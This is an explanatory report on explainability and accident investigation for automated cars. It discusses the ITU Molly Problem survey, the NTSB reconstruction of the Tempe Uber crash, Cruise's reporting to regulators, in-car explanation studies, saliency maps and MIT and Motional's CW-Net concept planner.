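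The group put its questions to the public online in October 2020. Nearly everyone expected the software to be aware of the collision (97%), to stop at the site (94%) and to alert the emergency services (94%). The other questions were about what the software should be able to recall afterwards. The main answers, from ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2022), were:

| Would you expect... | Yes | Unsure | No |
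|---|---|---|---|
| recall of the time of the collision | 99% | n/a | 1% |
| recall of its location | 99% | n/a | 1% |
| recall of when the software identified the risk | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| recall of whether it detected Molly | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| recall of whether it detected her as a human | 91% | 6% | 3% |
| recall of what it did to reduce the harm | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| similar recall for near misses | 88% | 5% | 7% |
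| a ban on driving by software without such recall | 72% | 15% | 12% |

These percentages come from a small group of volunteers. According to AI for Good's *Self-driving cars*, the organisers circulated the survey before a panel discussion at an ITU summit and had 300 responses by the time of the event. A random sample of that size would make the 72% accurate to within about five percentage points, but anyone who came across the invitation could respond, and people who follow ITU events on self-driving cars are unlikely to be typical of the public. So the survey can't show that 72% of people in any country would support a ban.

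The wording also made it easy to agree. None of the sixteen questions mentioned cost or privacy, although a car that can recall near misses has to record a lot of ordinary street life. "Would you expect" can also mean either "do you think it will" or "do you think it should". A later study by the same researchers, described in ITU's 2021 report, separated the two meanings. Most participants thought automated cars should call the police, stop and record the accident, and most also thought they would. Participants were less keen to pay for these abilities than to have them.

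The survey is more useful as a list of requirements. Hardly any respondents objected to any item about the crash itself, and the items are specific enough for an engineer to check whether a given car could supply them.

### Four questions and a common format

In ITU's *Explainability and Standards for Connected, Cooperative, Automated Mobility (CCAM)* (2023), a set of slides, the group's work is organised around four questions about the driving software:

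1. Did it understand the situation?
2. Did it understand the hazards?
3. Did it successfully carry out an action to reduce the risk?
4. Did its behaviour endanger people or property?

"Understand" overstates what the car does, but an outsider can check for what the group meant by it. To check whether the car understood the situation, an investigator compares the time, place and speed in its records with the real ones. To check whether it understood the hazards, the investigator looks for an entry for Molly, when the entry first appeared, and whether it was labelled as a person. The question about endangering people is harder, because someone has to decide how close is too close and how late is too late. The group left those thresholds to future work.

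To make the facts available, the group proposed that every maker's software should output its world model, a running description of the car's surroundings, in one common format. For the car itself, the format includes speed, heading, acceleration, steering angle and position in the lane. For each nearby road user, it includes an identity number, a time, a position, a velocity, a size, a label such as "pedestrian", and a figure for how confident the software is. A separate assessment program, in the car or on a remote computer, would check this data. Makers could use any format internally, as long as they translated it into the common one. The fields come from an existing European data dictionary for messages between vehicles.

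Suppose the car that hit Molly was doing 30 miles an hour, and its record for three seconds before the impact contains this entry: object 41, pedestrian, confidence 0.9, 40 metres ahead, moving left at walking pace. An investigator would know that the software had detected her as a human in time to stop. If the car then kept the same speed until the last second, the fault must have occurred after detection, when the software was predicting her path or planning the car's path.

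However, this format includes only what the software represented, so if the software missed Molly, there is no entry for her. An investigator can discover the omission only by comparing the list with camera footage or other evidence that she was there. If the software missed the collision too, nobody would know there was anything to investigate.

The group had more than 350 participants and proposed the format as an ITU standard in October 2022. It had planned to try the format at demonstration sites but settled for describing three existing sites, in the Netherlands, Singapore and London, "for practical reasons", according to ITU's 2022 report.

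### Tempe, second by second

The focus group likened Molly's case to the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in March 2018. Investigators of that crash obtained nearly all the facts on the group's list. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States to find their causes. It doesn't assign blame, and by law its reports can't be used in civil suits for damages. Uber gave the board a large amount of data from the trip and, at its request, played back what the sensors had recorded.

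Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car was in the right-hand lane and she was coming from its left. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software labelled her and where it predicted she would go:

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
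|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between not moving and along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
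| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane |

The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her and tracked her until the impact, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian. That might not have mattered much if the label had stayed the same. But each time it changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it treated her as an object that had just appeared, even though she had been walking steadily across the road.

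The label also determined how the software predicted her path. It normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, so whenever one of those labels lasted for more than a moment, it predicted that she would travel up the road beside the car. It treated an object labelled "other" as stationary. It could have predicted from her measured movement that she would cross away from a crosswalk, but only if it had kept labelling her a pedestrian.

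At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer round her to the right. By 1.2 seconds she was fully in the car's path and the plan no longer worked. The situation now counted as an emergency, which Uber defined as one that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or applying the brakes more suddenly than its limit allowed. In an emergency the software held off braking for one second, or until the human operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not warn the operator that this delay had begun. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to.

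When that second ended, the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision. The design didn't allow hard braking merely to make a collision less severe, so the car sounded an alert and started to slow gently. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before it, and braked after it.

When the software first labelled Herzberg a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before the impact, the car was still about 160 feet away. At that speed, it needed about 140 feet to stop within Uber's own limits on braking. By this rough calculation, a correct prediction at that point would have left just enough room to stop.

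Investigators could follow all this because Uber's software was modular and recorded each stage's output with a timestamp. They could compare these records with Uber's description of its design to distinguish labelling errors from errors in how the software used the labels. Uber then made two changes, neither of which required anyone to explain a neural network. The software would keep an object's history after its label changed, and it would brake as hard as its limits allowed even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision.

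The table doesn't show why the software classified a woman pushing a bicycle as a vehicle, or why it kept changing the label. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. Its evidence included footage from a camera facing the operator and her phone records, neither of which was in the software's log.

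### What Cruise told the regulators

After a Cruise car hit a woman in San Francisco in October 2023, the engineering firm Exponent, hired by the company's lawyers, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The car stopped after the impact, then tried to pull over because its software had misread the impact as a collision with the side of the car. A camera on the left had the woman's legs in view the whole time. The software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them, and the car drove on with her underneath.

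The next day, Cruise's staff met regulators and tried to show them the video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its conduct, reported in January 2024 that the staff had planned to let the regulators notice the dragging for themselves. Poor internet connections probably kept some regulators from seeing it clearly, and nobody from Cruise pointed it out, although many people at the company already knew. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which suspended the company's permits three weeks after the crash, said it had not seen that part of the footage at the meeting and had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed this and said it had shown the whole video.

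Cruise also left the dragging out of its written reports to the federal road-safety regulator. In September 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty for the omission. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

A better recorder would have made no difference here, because Cruise had the facts within hours. Regulators could get them only from the company's staff, who chose what to mention. In Tempe, too, the NTSB's second-by-second account depended on Uber handing over its data and explaining what the entries meant, which Uber did. A record that only the manufacturer can open or interpret is about as useful as the manufacturer is candid, so duties to report crashes matter as well as recorders.

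### The ethical black box and the recorders cars carry

Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, had already argued in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) that every robot and autonomous vehicle should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously store sensor data and the relevant parts of the machine's internal state. Most of this would be ordinary engineering data, and the word "ethical" refers to the device's purpose. Winfield and Jirotka thought that investigators would need it to find out how and why a robot had caused an accident, and that without it nobody could properly hold anyone responsible.

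Jirotka also co-wrote the survey of explanations in driving by Omeiza and colleagues, which applies the idea to Molly. The researchers would want the car's account to include the road rules and traffic signs it acted on as well as what it observed. This goes further than the ITU format, whose listed fields describe objects and movement but not rules. If the car entered a junction because its software had read a red light as green, a list of nearby road users might not reveal the error.

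Cars on sale today record much less. Most new ones have an event data recorder, which engineers developed largely to study how crashes affect the people inside. It keeps a few seconds of data from around a crash, including the car's speed, whether the driver was braking, whether people were wearing seat belts and when the airbags fired. It typically saves the data when an airbag fires or the car's speed changes by about five miles an hour within 150 milliseconds.

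Molly would not trigger it. If a car of mass M travelling at speed v hits a child of mass m and carries her along, the car slows by

mv / (M + m)

A two-tonne car that hits a 30-kilogram child at 30 miles an hour slows by about 0.4 miles an hour, less than a tenth of the change in speed that usually triggers the recorder. Some cars have a bonnet that springs up to protect pedestrians, and under UN rules its activation must also trigger the recorder. In Tempe, the impact with an adult and her bicycle at 39 miles an hour didn't set off the airbags.

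Cars with automated driving systems have a different device, called a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), which was designed to show whether the human or the system was driving. UN Regulation No. 157, which governments adopted in 2020 for automated lane-keeping on motorways, requires time-stamped entries for who was in control, requests for the human to take over, emergency manoeuvres and any collision the system detects. Balcombe's account to the 2020 panel, as reported by AI for Good, was slightly too narrow because it included only the first two. The regulation doesn't require a list of what the software detected around the car.

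| | Event data recorder | DSSAD | Proposed ITU format |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it produces data | Around a crash severe enough to trigger it | When control changes, or at events such as an emergency manoeuvre | Throughout the drive |
| Main contents | Speed, braking, seat belts, airbags | Who was driving, requests to take over, emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions | The car's movement, and the position, speed and label of each nearby road user |
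| Whether the software detected Molly | No | No | Yes, if the software keeps a list of objects |

In September 2020 the ITU used the Molly Problem in a presentation to the UN working party on automated vehicles, and suggested that both kinds of existing recorder should collect more data (ITU, 2020). Work on the DSSAD was still under way in 2025. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rule-making, lists a guidance document on it among the papers for a meeting that year of the UN forum that sets vehicle regulations.

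The Tempe crash is a good test of the two existing devices. An event data recorder, if anything had triggered it, would have stored a speed of 39 miles an hour and no braking by the driver before the impact. A DSSAD would have logged that the operator took control 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, so a human was in control at impact. Both records would have been accurate, but an investigator with nothing else could have concluded that a human driver had hit her without braking.

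The DSSAD is even less useful in a driverless taxi or in Molly's car. Its data is used to settle disputes between a driver and a manufacturer over who was driving, and neither vehicle has a driver.

### When there is no list to record

Even a full record like Uber's doesn't show why a trained network produced a particular label, and storing more data of the same kind won't help. Explaining the label requires methods for examining the network's internal workings.

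The ITU format depends on translating the software's world model, but a car that runs on an end-to-end network may have no list of objects to translate.

If such a car hit Molly, it could still have stored the time, the place, its speed, the camera footage and every path the network chose. An investigator could watch the footage, note when she came into view, and check when the network first chose a path that slowed the car. That would answer the questions about the situation and the car's actions. But if the network never chose such a path, the investigator couldn't tell whether it had failed to distinguish her from the background or had misjudged her movement. Uber's repair depended on this distinction. Engineers who knew only that the car had failed to slow for Herzberg would have had no reason to suspect that the software was discarding her earlier positions.

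A company can supply the missing list by training the network to produce one as a side task, as some designs already do. The car could then store "pedestrian, 0.9" for Molly, and the company could answer the survey's question about whether the software had detected her as a human. But that answer might mislead people, because the network can produce the list and the path from partly separate calculations. A correct entry for Molly therefore doesn't prove that her presence affected where the car went.

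One way to check whether Molly affected the car's path is to run the network again on the stored footage with her edited out. If the path barely changes, she made little difference to it, whatever the list contained. To run this test, the investigator needs the original sensor data and the exact version of the software that was driving. The NTSB recorded the version in the Tempe crash as 2018.071.3pl. A company that updates its cars every few weeks would have to keep a working copy of every version it had put on the road.

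## Explanations for drivers and passengers during the journey

When a self-driving car brakes, the people inside want information they can use at once to predict what the car will do next and decide whether to intervene. The explanation has to be short and arrive within a second or two of the car's action, so a record that investigators read weeks after a crash doesn't help them. Researchers can test whether an explanation works by varying the message they give people in a simulator or a real car.

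### One sudden stop, several messages

Suppose a car is going straight on at a junction where the light is green. A cyclist rides out from the left against a red light, and the car brakes hard. The person in the driver's seat was looking at the green light and doesn't know why the car has stopped. The car could play any of these messages:

| Type of message | At the junction | What the person can do with it |
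|---|---|---|
| Action ("how" or "what") | "Car is braking." | Very little, since anyone in the car can feel it |
| Reason ("why") | "Cyclist crossing." | Look for the cyclist, and expect the car to move off afterwards |
| Action and reason | "Car is braking because a cyclist is crossing." | The same, after a longer wait |
| Contrastive ("why not") | "Not going on green because a cyclist is still in the junction." | Rule out the worry that the car misread the light |
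| Counterfactual ("what if") | "The car would have gone on if the cyclist had waited." | Predict what the car will do when the next cyclist waits |

Giving a reason also helps the driver catch the car's mistakes. If the explanation is that the car is braking for a cyclist, and there is no cyclist, the car has braked for nothing and the driver may need to accelerate before someone hits it from behind. The message "Car is braking" can't reveal this error because it is true whether or not there is a cyclist.

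A contrastive message works only if it addresses what the person expected. One driver may wonder why the car didn't go on green. Another may wonder why it didn't steer round the cyclist, and needs to hear that there was a van in the next lane. The software has to guess which alternative the driver has in mind or wait for a question. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2024) describes an earlier study in which Daniel Omeiza and others compared answers to "why", "why not", "what if" and "how" questions, and found that the "why not" answers improved people's understanding the most. Nobody has time to ask a question during a hard stop, so these answers are better suited to the moments after it.

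Human drivers who talk through their driving tend to give the reason before the plan. *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary* (2022) analyses the commentary of one driver, who usually named what he had seen, where it was and what it was doing before announcing his plan. He sometimes added the road rule behind the plan.

### "How" and "why" in a Stanford simulator

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) reports the best-known experiment on these messages. Sixty-four Stanford students, aged 18 to 27, sat in the front half of a Ford Mustang facing three large screens and drove a simulated 12-kilometre course. They drove themselves, but the car braked automatically when something like debris or a jaywalker suddenly appeared. Each time, one group heard "Car is braking", which the researchers called a "how" message. Another heard "Obstacle ahead", a "why"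 message. A third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and a fourth heard nothing.

The researchers compared six measures of driving, including collisions, speeding and missed stop signs. The groups differed on only one, the number of times the car went over the edge of the road. Students who heard only "Car is braking" averaged 2.81 times, compared with 1.06 for those who heard the combined message. "Obstacle ahead" by itself made no difference compared with silence. According to the paper's summary, "why" messages led to better driving, but that is true only in comparison with "Car is braking".

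It is odd that a message about braking would affect steering. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" made students feel the car was in charge, so they became passive about steering too, although it was still their job. That is possible, but the study didn't measure it. The result may also be due to chance. Based on the published statistics, a difference this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time on any one measure, but about 6% of the time on at least one of six unrelated measures.

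The students rated the car about 24 out of 40 for qualities such as helpfulness and reliability when it gave a reason, and 21 when it didn't. According to the paper, they felt worst with the combined message, which went with the best steering. The researchers attribute this to overload. The seven words take nearly three seconds to say at an ordinary pace, but the car braked only about a second after the voice began, so it was already slowing before the sentence ended. However, the printed mood scores contradict the text, because the group that supposedly felt worst has the higher score on a scale where higher is meant to be better. The evidence that the combined message annoyed people is therefore weaker than later papers citing this one suggest.

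### Which moments need a message

In *To Explain or Not to Explain*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked when people want an explanation at all. They showed 18 people, mostly students, 38 short clips of driving and told them to imagine being passengers. After each clip, the participants rated how necessary an explanation was on a scale from 1 to 10.

The average rating ranged from 2.27 for one clip to 8.22 for another, so the scene clearly mattered. But people also disagreed widely about the same clip. The typical spread (the standard deviation) was 2.97, slightly more than the roughly 2.87 expected if people had picked whole numbers from 1 to 10 at random. They agreed most about a sudden brake and least about a car gradually speeding up. Participants whom the researchers classed as aggressive drivers gave ratings 18% lower than those they classed as cautious.

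Near-crashes correlated most strongly with the need for an explanation, but the correlation was only 0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in the ratings. For stop signs it was close to zero, even though cars slow down at them. Shen and colleagues suspect that people want an explanation when the car does something unexpected, and people expect a car to stop at a stop sign. They left testing this idea to later work.

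The same paper describes a much larger set of 1,103 clips. Five students labelled them with when an explanation should come, how it should be worded and how necessary it was. The researchers then trained a network on these clips to predict when to explain. Its best score was 0.68, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scored 0.54, so it would often give explanations at the wrong moment.

University of Michigan researchers used a driving simulator to test when an automated car should explain its actions. When the car met a situation such as an approaching police vehicle or a car stopped on the shoulder, it explained its plan beforehand, explained afterwards, gave no explanation or asked the driver for permission. Explanations raised trust only when they came before the car acted. The researchers had expected more information to increase trust and reduce anxiety, according to the university's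 *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?* *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019), the paper on the study, notes that explanations had not always raised trust in earlier experiments.

It is hard to design for all of these findings at once, because people agree most that they need an explanation in an emergency, when the car has the least time to give one in advance. Software can easily announce that it is about to move over for a police car, but a cyclist at a junction may appear only a second before the car has to brake, which leaves time for two words at most.

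Pictures can partly avoid this problem because people take them in faster than sentences. In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) took passengers on real roads and used mixed reality to overlay graphics on their view. The graphics showed what the car had detected, where its attention was, or both, and appeared either all the time or only in risky situations. Showing what the car had detected improved passengers' sense of safety, trust and awareness of the traffic without adding to their mental effort, even though it gave no reasons. Limiting the display to risky moments helped mainly when passengers had too much to take in.

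*Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) describes a study that used a "wizard", an experimenter who secretly plays the part of the automation. If a person was driving, the objects on the display did not make the car slow down or turn. Passengers' trust rose anyway, which is a reason to interpret measures of trust carefully.

### When the messages are wrong

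Real self-driving cars sometimes mislabel objects, and *A transparency paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) tested how passengers feel when they find out. In virtual reality, 39 people each took three rides of about four minutes, in varying order, in a car they couldn't control. On one ride, the spoken messages were vague and used "vehicle" for a bicycle or a bus. On the other two, the messages were specific, so passengers could hear any mistake. After each ride, the participants rated their feelings from 1 to 7.

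| Messages | Audible mistakes | Example | Felt safe | Felt anxious | Wanted to take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | None | "Traffic sign", for a red light | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific, nearly all correct | 1 of 22 | "Van", for a car | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific, half wrong | 12 of 24 | "Switched off", for a green traffic light | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

The car obeyed every road rule and hit nothing on all three rides, because the researchers had put the mistakes only into the messages. Passengers were still clearly more anxious on the ride with many mistakes than on either of the others. Their anxiety was reasonable, because they couldn't know that the labels had no effect on the driving, and in Tempe a changing label had contributed to someone's death.

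Passengers felt about as safe with the vague messages as with the specific messages that were nearly all correct, although Omeiza and colleagues had expected the vague ones to make them feel safer. This is a problem for anyone who hopes the market will reward openness, because a company that judges its messages by how calm passengers feel has no reason to prefer the specific ones. Vague messages would also keep passengers just as calm if the car's detection got worse.

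Some mistakes in a car's explanations are easier to notice than others. *What Did My Car Say?* (2024) used messages such as "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road" when the person crossing was a pedestrian, and "Merging right" when the car was slowing down. A passenger looking at her phone can feel that the car isn't merging, but she has to look up to see that the person crossing is a pedestrian.

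### Trust and correct prediction

Most of these studies asked people how much they trusted the car, and many papers count higher reported trust as a success. *TimelyTale* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) argues that explanations should match people's trust to what the car can do, which sometimes means lowering that trust.

An invented example shows how far apart the two aims can be. Say a car makes 100 sudden manoeuvres, of which 95 are right and five are mistakes, and a supervising driver's trust averages 7 out of 10 with no messages. A soothing message that sounds equally convincing every time raises this to 8 throughout. An informative message raises it to 7.2 when the car is right and drops it to 2 when the car is wrong, so the average is

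(95 × 7.2 + 5 × 2) / 100 = 6.94

The soothing message would score highest on a questionnaire about average trust, and the informative message would score lower than silence. But only the informative message would get the driver to step in when the car was wrong.

A better measure is the share of the car's mistakes that the driver corrects, minus the share of its correct manoeuvres that the driver interferes with. Drivers who never intervene score zero, as do those who always intervene. A driver who corrects four of the five mistakes and interferes with five of the 95 correct manoeuvres scores 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75.

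Hardly any of the evidence above can provide that figure. The Stanford car braked only for real hazards, and the virtual-reality car never made a driving error. Shen and colleagues measured trust by asking people which seat they would choose in a car that explained itself, but no participant had heard such a car. The experiments show how people feel about a car that drives properly. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) addresses a more relevant question. It concludes that well-designed explanations helped drivers orient themselves in unexpected situations and judge the car's behaviour accurately, which led to higher trust.

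Messages during the journey may not be the best way to teach drivers what a car can't do. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues describe one study in which drivers quickly adjusted their trust once a car had plainly shown its limits. In another, drivers trained with an automated system reacted faster in emergencies than untrained drivers, and their trust better matched the system's abilities.

### The driver who must act and the passenger who can't

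A driver supervising an assistance system is responsible for the car and may have only a second to correct it, and listening to each word uses up part of that second. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces* draws on the Stanford study to recommend alerts at a few moments, such as a request to take over, a failed sensor or a large change in driving conditions, instead of a running commentary. At the junction, "Cyclist, left" tells the driver where to look and leaves out the braking, which the driver can feel. Speed matters more than wording. The alert in the Uber car in Tempe sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for any message to help.

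A robotaxi passenger has no such duty. She can usually ask the car to pull over or call the company, but she can't brake for the cyclist. Explanations are mostly for her comfort, and they can disturb her if she is reading, working or asleep. Kim and colleagues point out in *TimelyTale* that a passenger absorbed in a film may miss a message on a screen, while a spoken message can reach her but interrupts the film. Given how much people disagreed in the study of driving clips, it makes sense to let passengers switch the messages off or ask for more. A supervising driver shouldn't be able to silence warnings as freely.

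In the virtual-reality study, passengers wanted to take over more on the ride with many wrong labels than on the vague one. In a robotaxi that wish only makes the trip unpleasant, but in a supervised car it could lead the driver to step in and save the cyclist, provided that the wrong labels are a sign of trouble in the driving. Passengers have some claim to accurate messages too, since they have to decide whether to ride again and whether to put their children in the car.

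The software in a car on the road also has to determine the reasons for the messages it gives. In the Stanford study, the researchers had programmed the braking, so they knew that "Obstacle ahead" was true. Omeiza and colleagues used a separate program that predicted the car's action from the objects around it and identified those that most influenced the prediction. They edited the results by hand. When the program predicted wrongly, hand-written rules supplied a reason from the simulator's list of what was there. A car with an end-to-end network has no such list. Its makers can try to extract a reason from the network, as researchers did in tests of a method called CW-Net with a safety driver at the wheel. They can also have a language model write a reason, but it may sound fluent and still be false.

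## Explanations drawn from inside the driving network

When a test car brakes for no visible reason, its engineers want to know what in the network caused it to brake. A message such as "Cyclist crossing" may be true without answering this, because the cyclist may have played no part in the calculation that slowed the car. Engineers want an explanation that identifies something in the network's input or internal calculations and implies that the car would have acted differently if that thing had been different. They can then fix the cause of a fault, as Pomerleau did with the grass. Safety drivers, who take over when a test car's software fails, want the same kind of explanation so that they can tell where the software will fail next.

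Pomerleau's method of looking at the weights doesn't work for much larger networks. Some researchers have instead marked the parts of the camera image that influenced the network. Others have rebuilt part of the network so that its decisions pass through a few named quantities.

### Nvidia's saliency maps

A saliency map is a copy of the camera image in which each point's brightness shows how much that point contributed to the network's output. In 2017 Nvidia's engineers published a way to draw one for their steering network, by then called PilotNet.

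PilotNet has five early layers that slide small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a grid of numbers that are high wherever its pattern appears. The grids get coarser in later layers, and the remaining layers turn the last grids into a steering value. To draw the map, Nvidia's program averages each layer's grids into one. It enlarges the coarsest average to the size of the one before it, multiplies the two point by point, and repeats this with the result until the map is as large as the camera picture. The multiplication suppresses details that score low in later layers. The edge of a billboard might score 0.9 in an early layer, but if the same spot scores 0.1 in a later one, the product is only 0.09.

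The maps highlighted lane markings, road edges and other cars, as well as roadside bushes, which a programmer might not have thought to list. To check the maps, the engineers moved only the highlighted objects sideways in the picture. The steering changed almost as much as when they moved the whole picture, and much less when they moved only the background.

This check was necessary because the program calculates the map only from the layers with filters and leaves out the later layers, which do the steering. If someone replaced those later layers with random numbers, the car would steer wildly, but the map for any given picture would be the same.

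### Covering part of the picture

Jinkyu Kim and John Canny, at the University of California, Berkeley, included a test of cause in their method. Their 2017 paper *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* used a network with an attention layer, which gives each region of the picture a weight. The weights sum to one, and regions with larger weights contribute more to the steering. A map of the weights shows which regions could have influenced the car.

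Kim and Canny found that some of these regions made no difference to the steering. They grouped the highlighted points into patches, covered one patch at a time in the original picture, and ran the network again. If the steering hardly changed, they removed the patch from the map. On three sets of recordings totalling 16 hours of driving, this produced simpler maps, and the remaining patches included features that human drivers also use. The attention layer did not make the steering less accurate.

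Covering a patch of the picture gives better evidence than highlighting it, but the test can produce both false positives and false negatives. A picture with a hole in it is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may react to the hole rather than the missing object. The test can also miss a real cause when the picture contains a substitute. If a network can follow either the left or the right lane marking, covering just one changes nothing, so both are wrongly ruled out when tested separately, even though the car would leave the road if both disappeared.

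### Why a highlighted region may not be a cause

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on the network. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output, and drew the maps again. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that explains the trained network should change. They also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels, which left nothing meaningful to learn.

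Some methods passed the random-weights test. Others, including a popular one called guided backpropagation, produced nearly the same map after the researchers had destroyed much of what the network had learned. Those maps looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, but a simple edge detector can do that without a network. Adebayo and colleagues did not test driving networks or Nvidia's method, but Nvidia's maps would necessarily fail the first steps of the test because they don't use the final layers. The evidence that PilotNet steered by the highlighted objects comes from moving the objects, not from the maps.

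Even an accurate map can mislead people if the network has learned the wrong rule. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described a camera that can see the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained to imitate the driver can learn to brake when the light is on. If the camera takes ten pictures a second and the driver brakes for three seconds, this rule is right for 29 of the 30 recorded pictures. It misses only the first, which is the one in which the driver decides to brake. On the road the network would never start braking, because the light comes on only once the car is braking.

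De Haan and colleagues produced the same failure in video games by adding the player's previous action to the screen. Networks trained with this extra information played much worse than networks trained without it.

A saliency map would highlight the dashboard light, and covering the light would change the network's output, so the light is a cause of that output even though it is an effect of the human driver's braking. An engineer would probably notice a bright patch on the dashboard. The same mistake is harder to notice in a network that receives several recent pictures, because the motion of the whole scene shows that the car is already slowing down. The map might then highlight the road and the car in front, where the engineer expects it to.

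### A planner that scores 146 paths

Saliency maps suit networks that take in pictures, but many planners receive a list of objects from an earlier stage, so there is no picture to highlight. Researchers at MIT and Motional, a robotaxi company that grew partly out of Karl Iagnemma's nuTonomy, developed a method for a planner of this kind, called the Concept-Wrapper Network or CW-Net. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues described it in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, published in Nature on 2 September 2026. Eoin Kenny, who led the work, says in MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* that live explanations let people "test the system during deployment" instead of wondering why the car stopped.

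The planner they started from works in four steps:

1. A generator, G, proposes 146 paths the car could follow over the next few seconds. Most come from a formula that produces smooth paths to points along the route.
2. A scene encoder, H, turns the list of nearby objects into a set of numbers, h.
3. A second encoder, E, combines h with each path τ to produce a set of numbers describing that path in that scene.
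4. A final layer, R, turns those numbers into a score, which is higher the more the path resembles what a human driver would do.

The car follows the path with the highest score:

chosen path = argmax R(E(h, τ)), over all 146 paths τ

"Argmax" means the path with the highest score. The team trained the planner on 80 hours of expert human driving. An engineer can read the object list, the 146 paths and their scores, but can't tell from the numbers E produces why one path scored higher than another.

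### Replacing the last layer with named concepts

CW-Net removes R and puts two new parts in its place. A concept classifier, C, converts the numbers for each path into eight or ten new numbers, one for each concept on a fixed list. The concepts include "approaching stopped vehicle", "close to another vehicle" (within three metres), "close to cyclist", "intersection" and "slow". A new scoring layer, R′, then scores the path from the concepts alone:

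chosen path = argmax R′(C(E(h, τ))), over all 146 paths τ

The dashboard shows the concept values for the chosen path as percentages. The researchers trained only C and R′ and froze G, H and E, so the rest of the planner is unchanged.

Training had two goals. The classifier had to match labels attached to the recorded scenes, such as whether the car had been near a cyclist, and the scoring layer had to choose the same path as the original planner. The training program measured the error on each goal and minimised the average of the two:

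total error = ½ (concept error + path error)

One version of CW-Net used 500,000 scenes and eight concepts, and the other used three million scenes and ten concepts. Each scene came with 146 paths, so the classifier had 73 million examples to learn from in the first version and 438 million in the second.

The new layers made the planner more readable with almost no loss in driving performance. On nuPlan, a public benchmark that replays recorded traffic in simulation, CW-Net's results were within 1% of the original planner's on every measure. Rudin asks for this kind of comparison, but the result only partly answers her, because only the last step became readable and the concepts still come from a frozen black box.

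The original planner also had faults. It avoided collisions in more than 90% of simulated runs when following a lane or slowing from speed, but in only 81% when starting from a standstill. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Motional's own account of the work, Tomov (2026) calls it an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps". Those gaps made it useful for studying unexpected behaviour, but results from an earlier version may not apply to the planner in Motional's current cars.

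### How often the labels are right

Kenny and colleagues tested the concept classifier on scenes they had kept out of training. On average across the concepts, it had an accuracy of 54%, reported a concept in 77% of the scenes that contained it (recall), and was correct in 23% of its reports (precision).

A concept with exactly these average figures would be present in about 164 of 1,000 scenes. The classifier would report it in 126 of those and miss it in 38, but would also report it in about 422 scenes where it was absent. A classifier that never reported the concept would be right 84% of the time. The real concepts varied widely around the averages. On a combined score of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 1, "slow" scored 0.82 and "close to cyclist" scored near zero.

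These figures don't fit well with MIT News's description of the output as "accurate, understandable explanations". Kenny and colleagues are more candid, and argue that a badly recognised concept can still be informative. If the classifier can't tell red lights from green ones using the planner's internal numbers, the planner may not be distinguishing them either, which would explain why it runs red lights. This is a reasonable lead for an engineer with time to investigate, but a driver who sees "approaching stopped vehicle" on the dashboard needs to know immediately whether the message is correct, and it will often be wrong.

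### The parked cars

The team installed CW-Net in a Motional car and drove it on a private track with a safety driver, a support engineer and a researcher on board. They gave the car destinations, waited for it to do something odd on its own, and asked the driver to think aloud before and after considering the concept readings.

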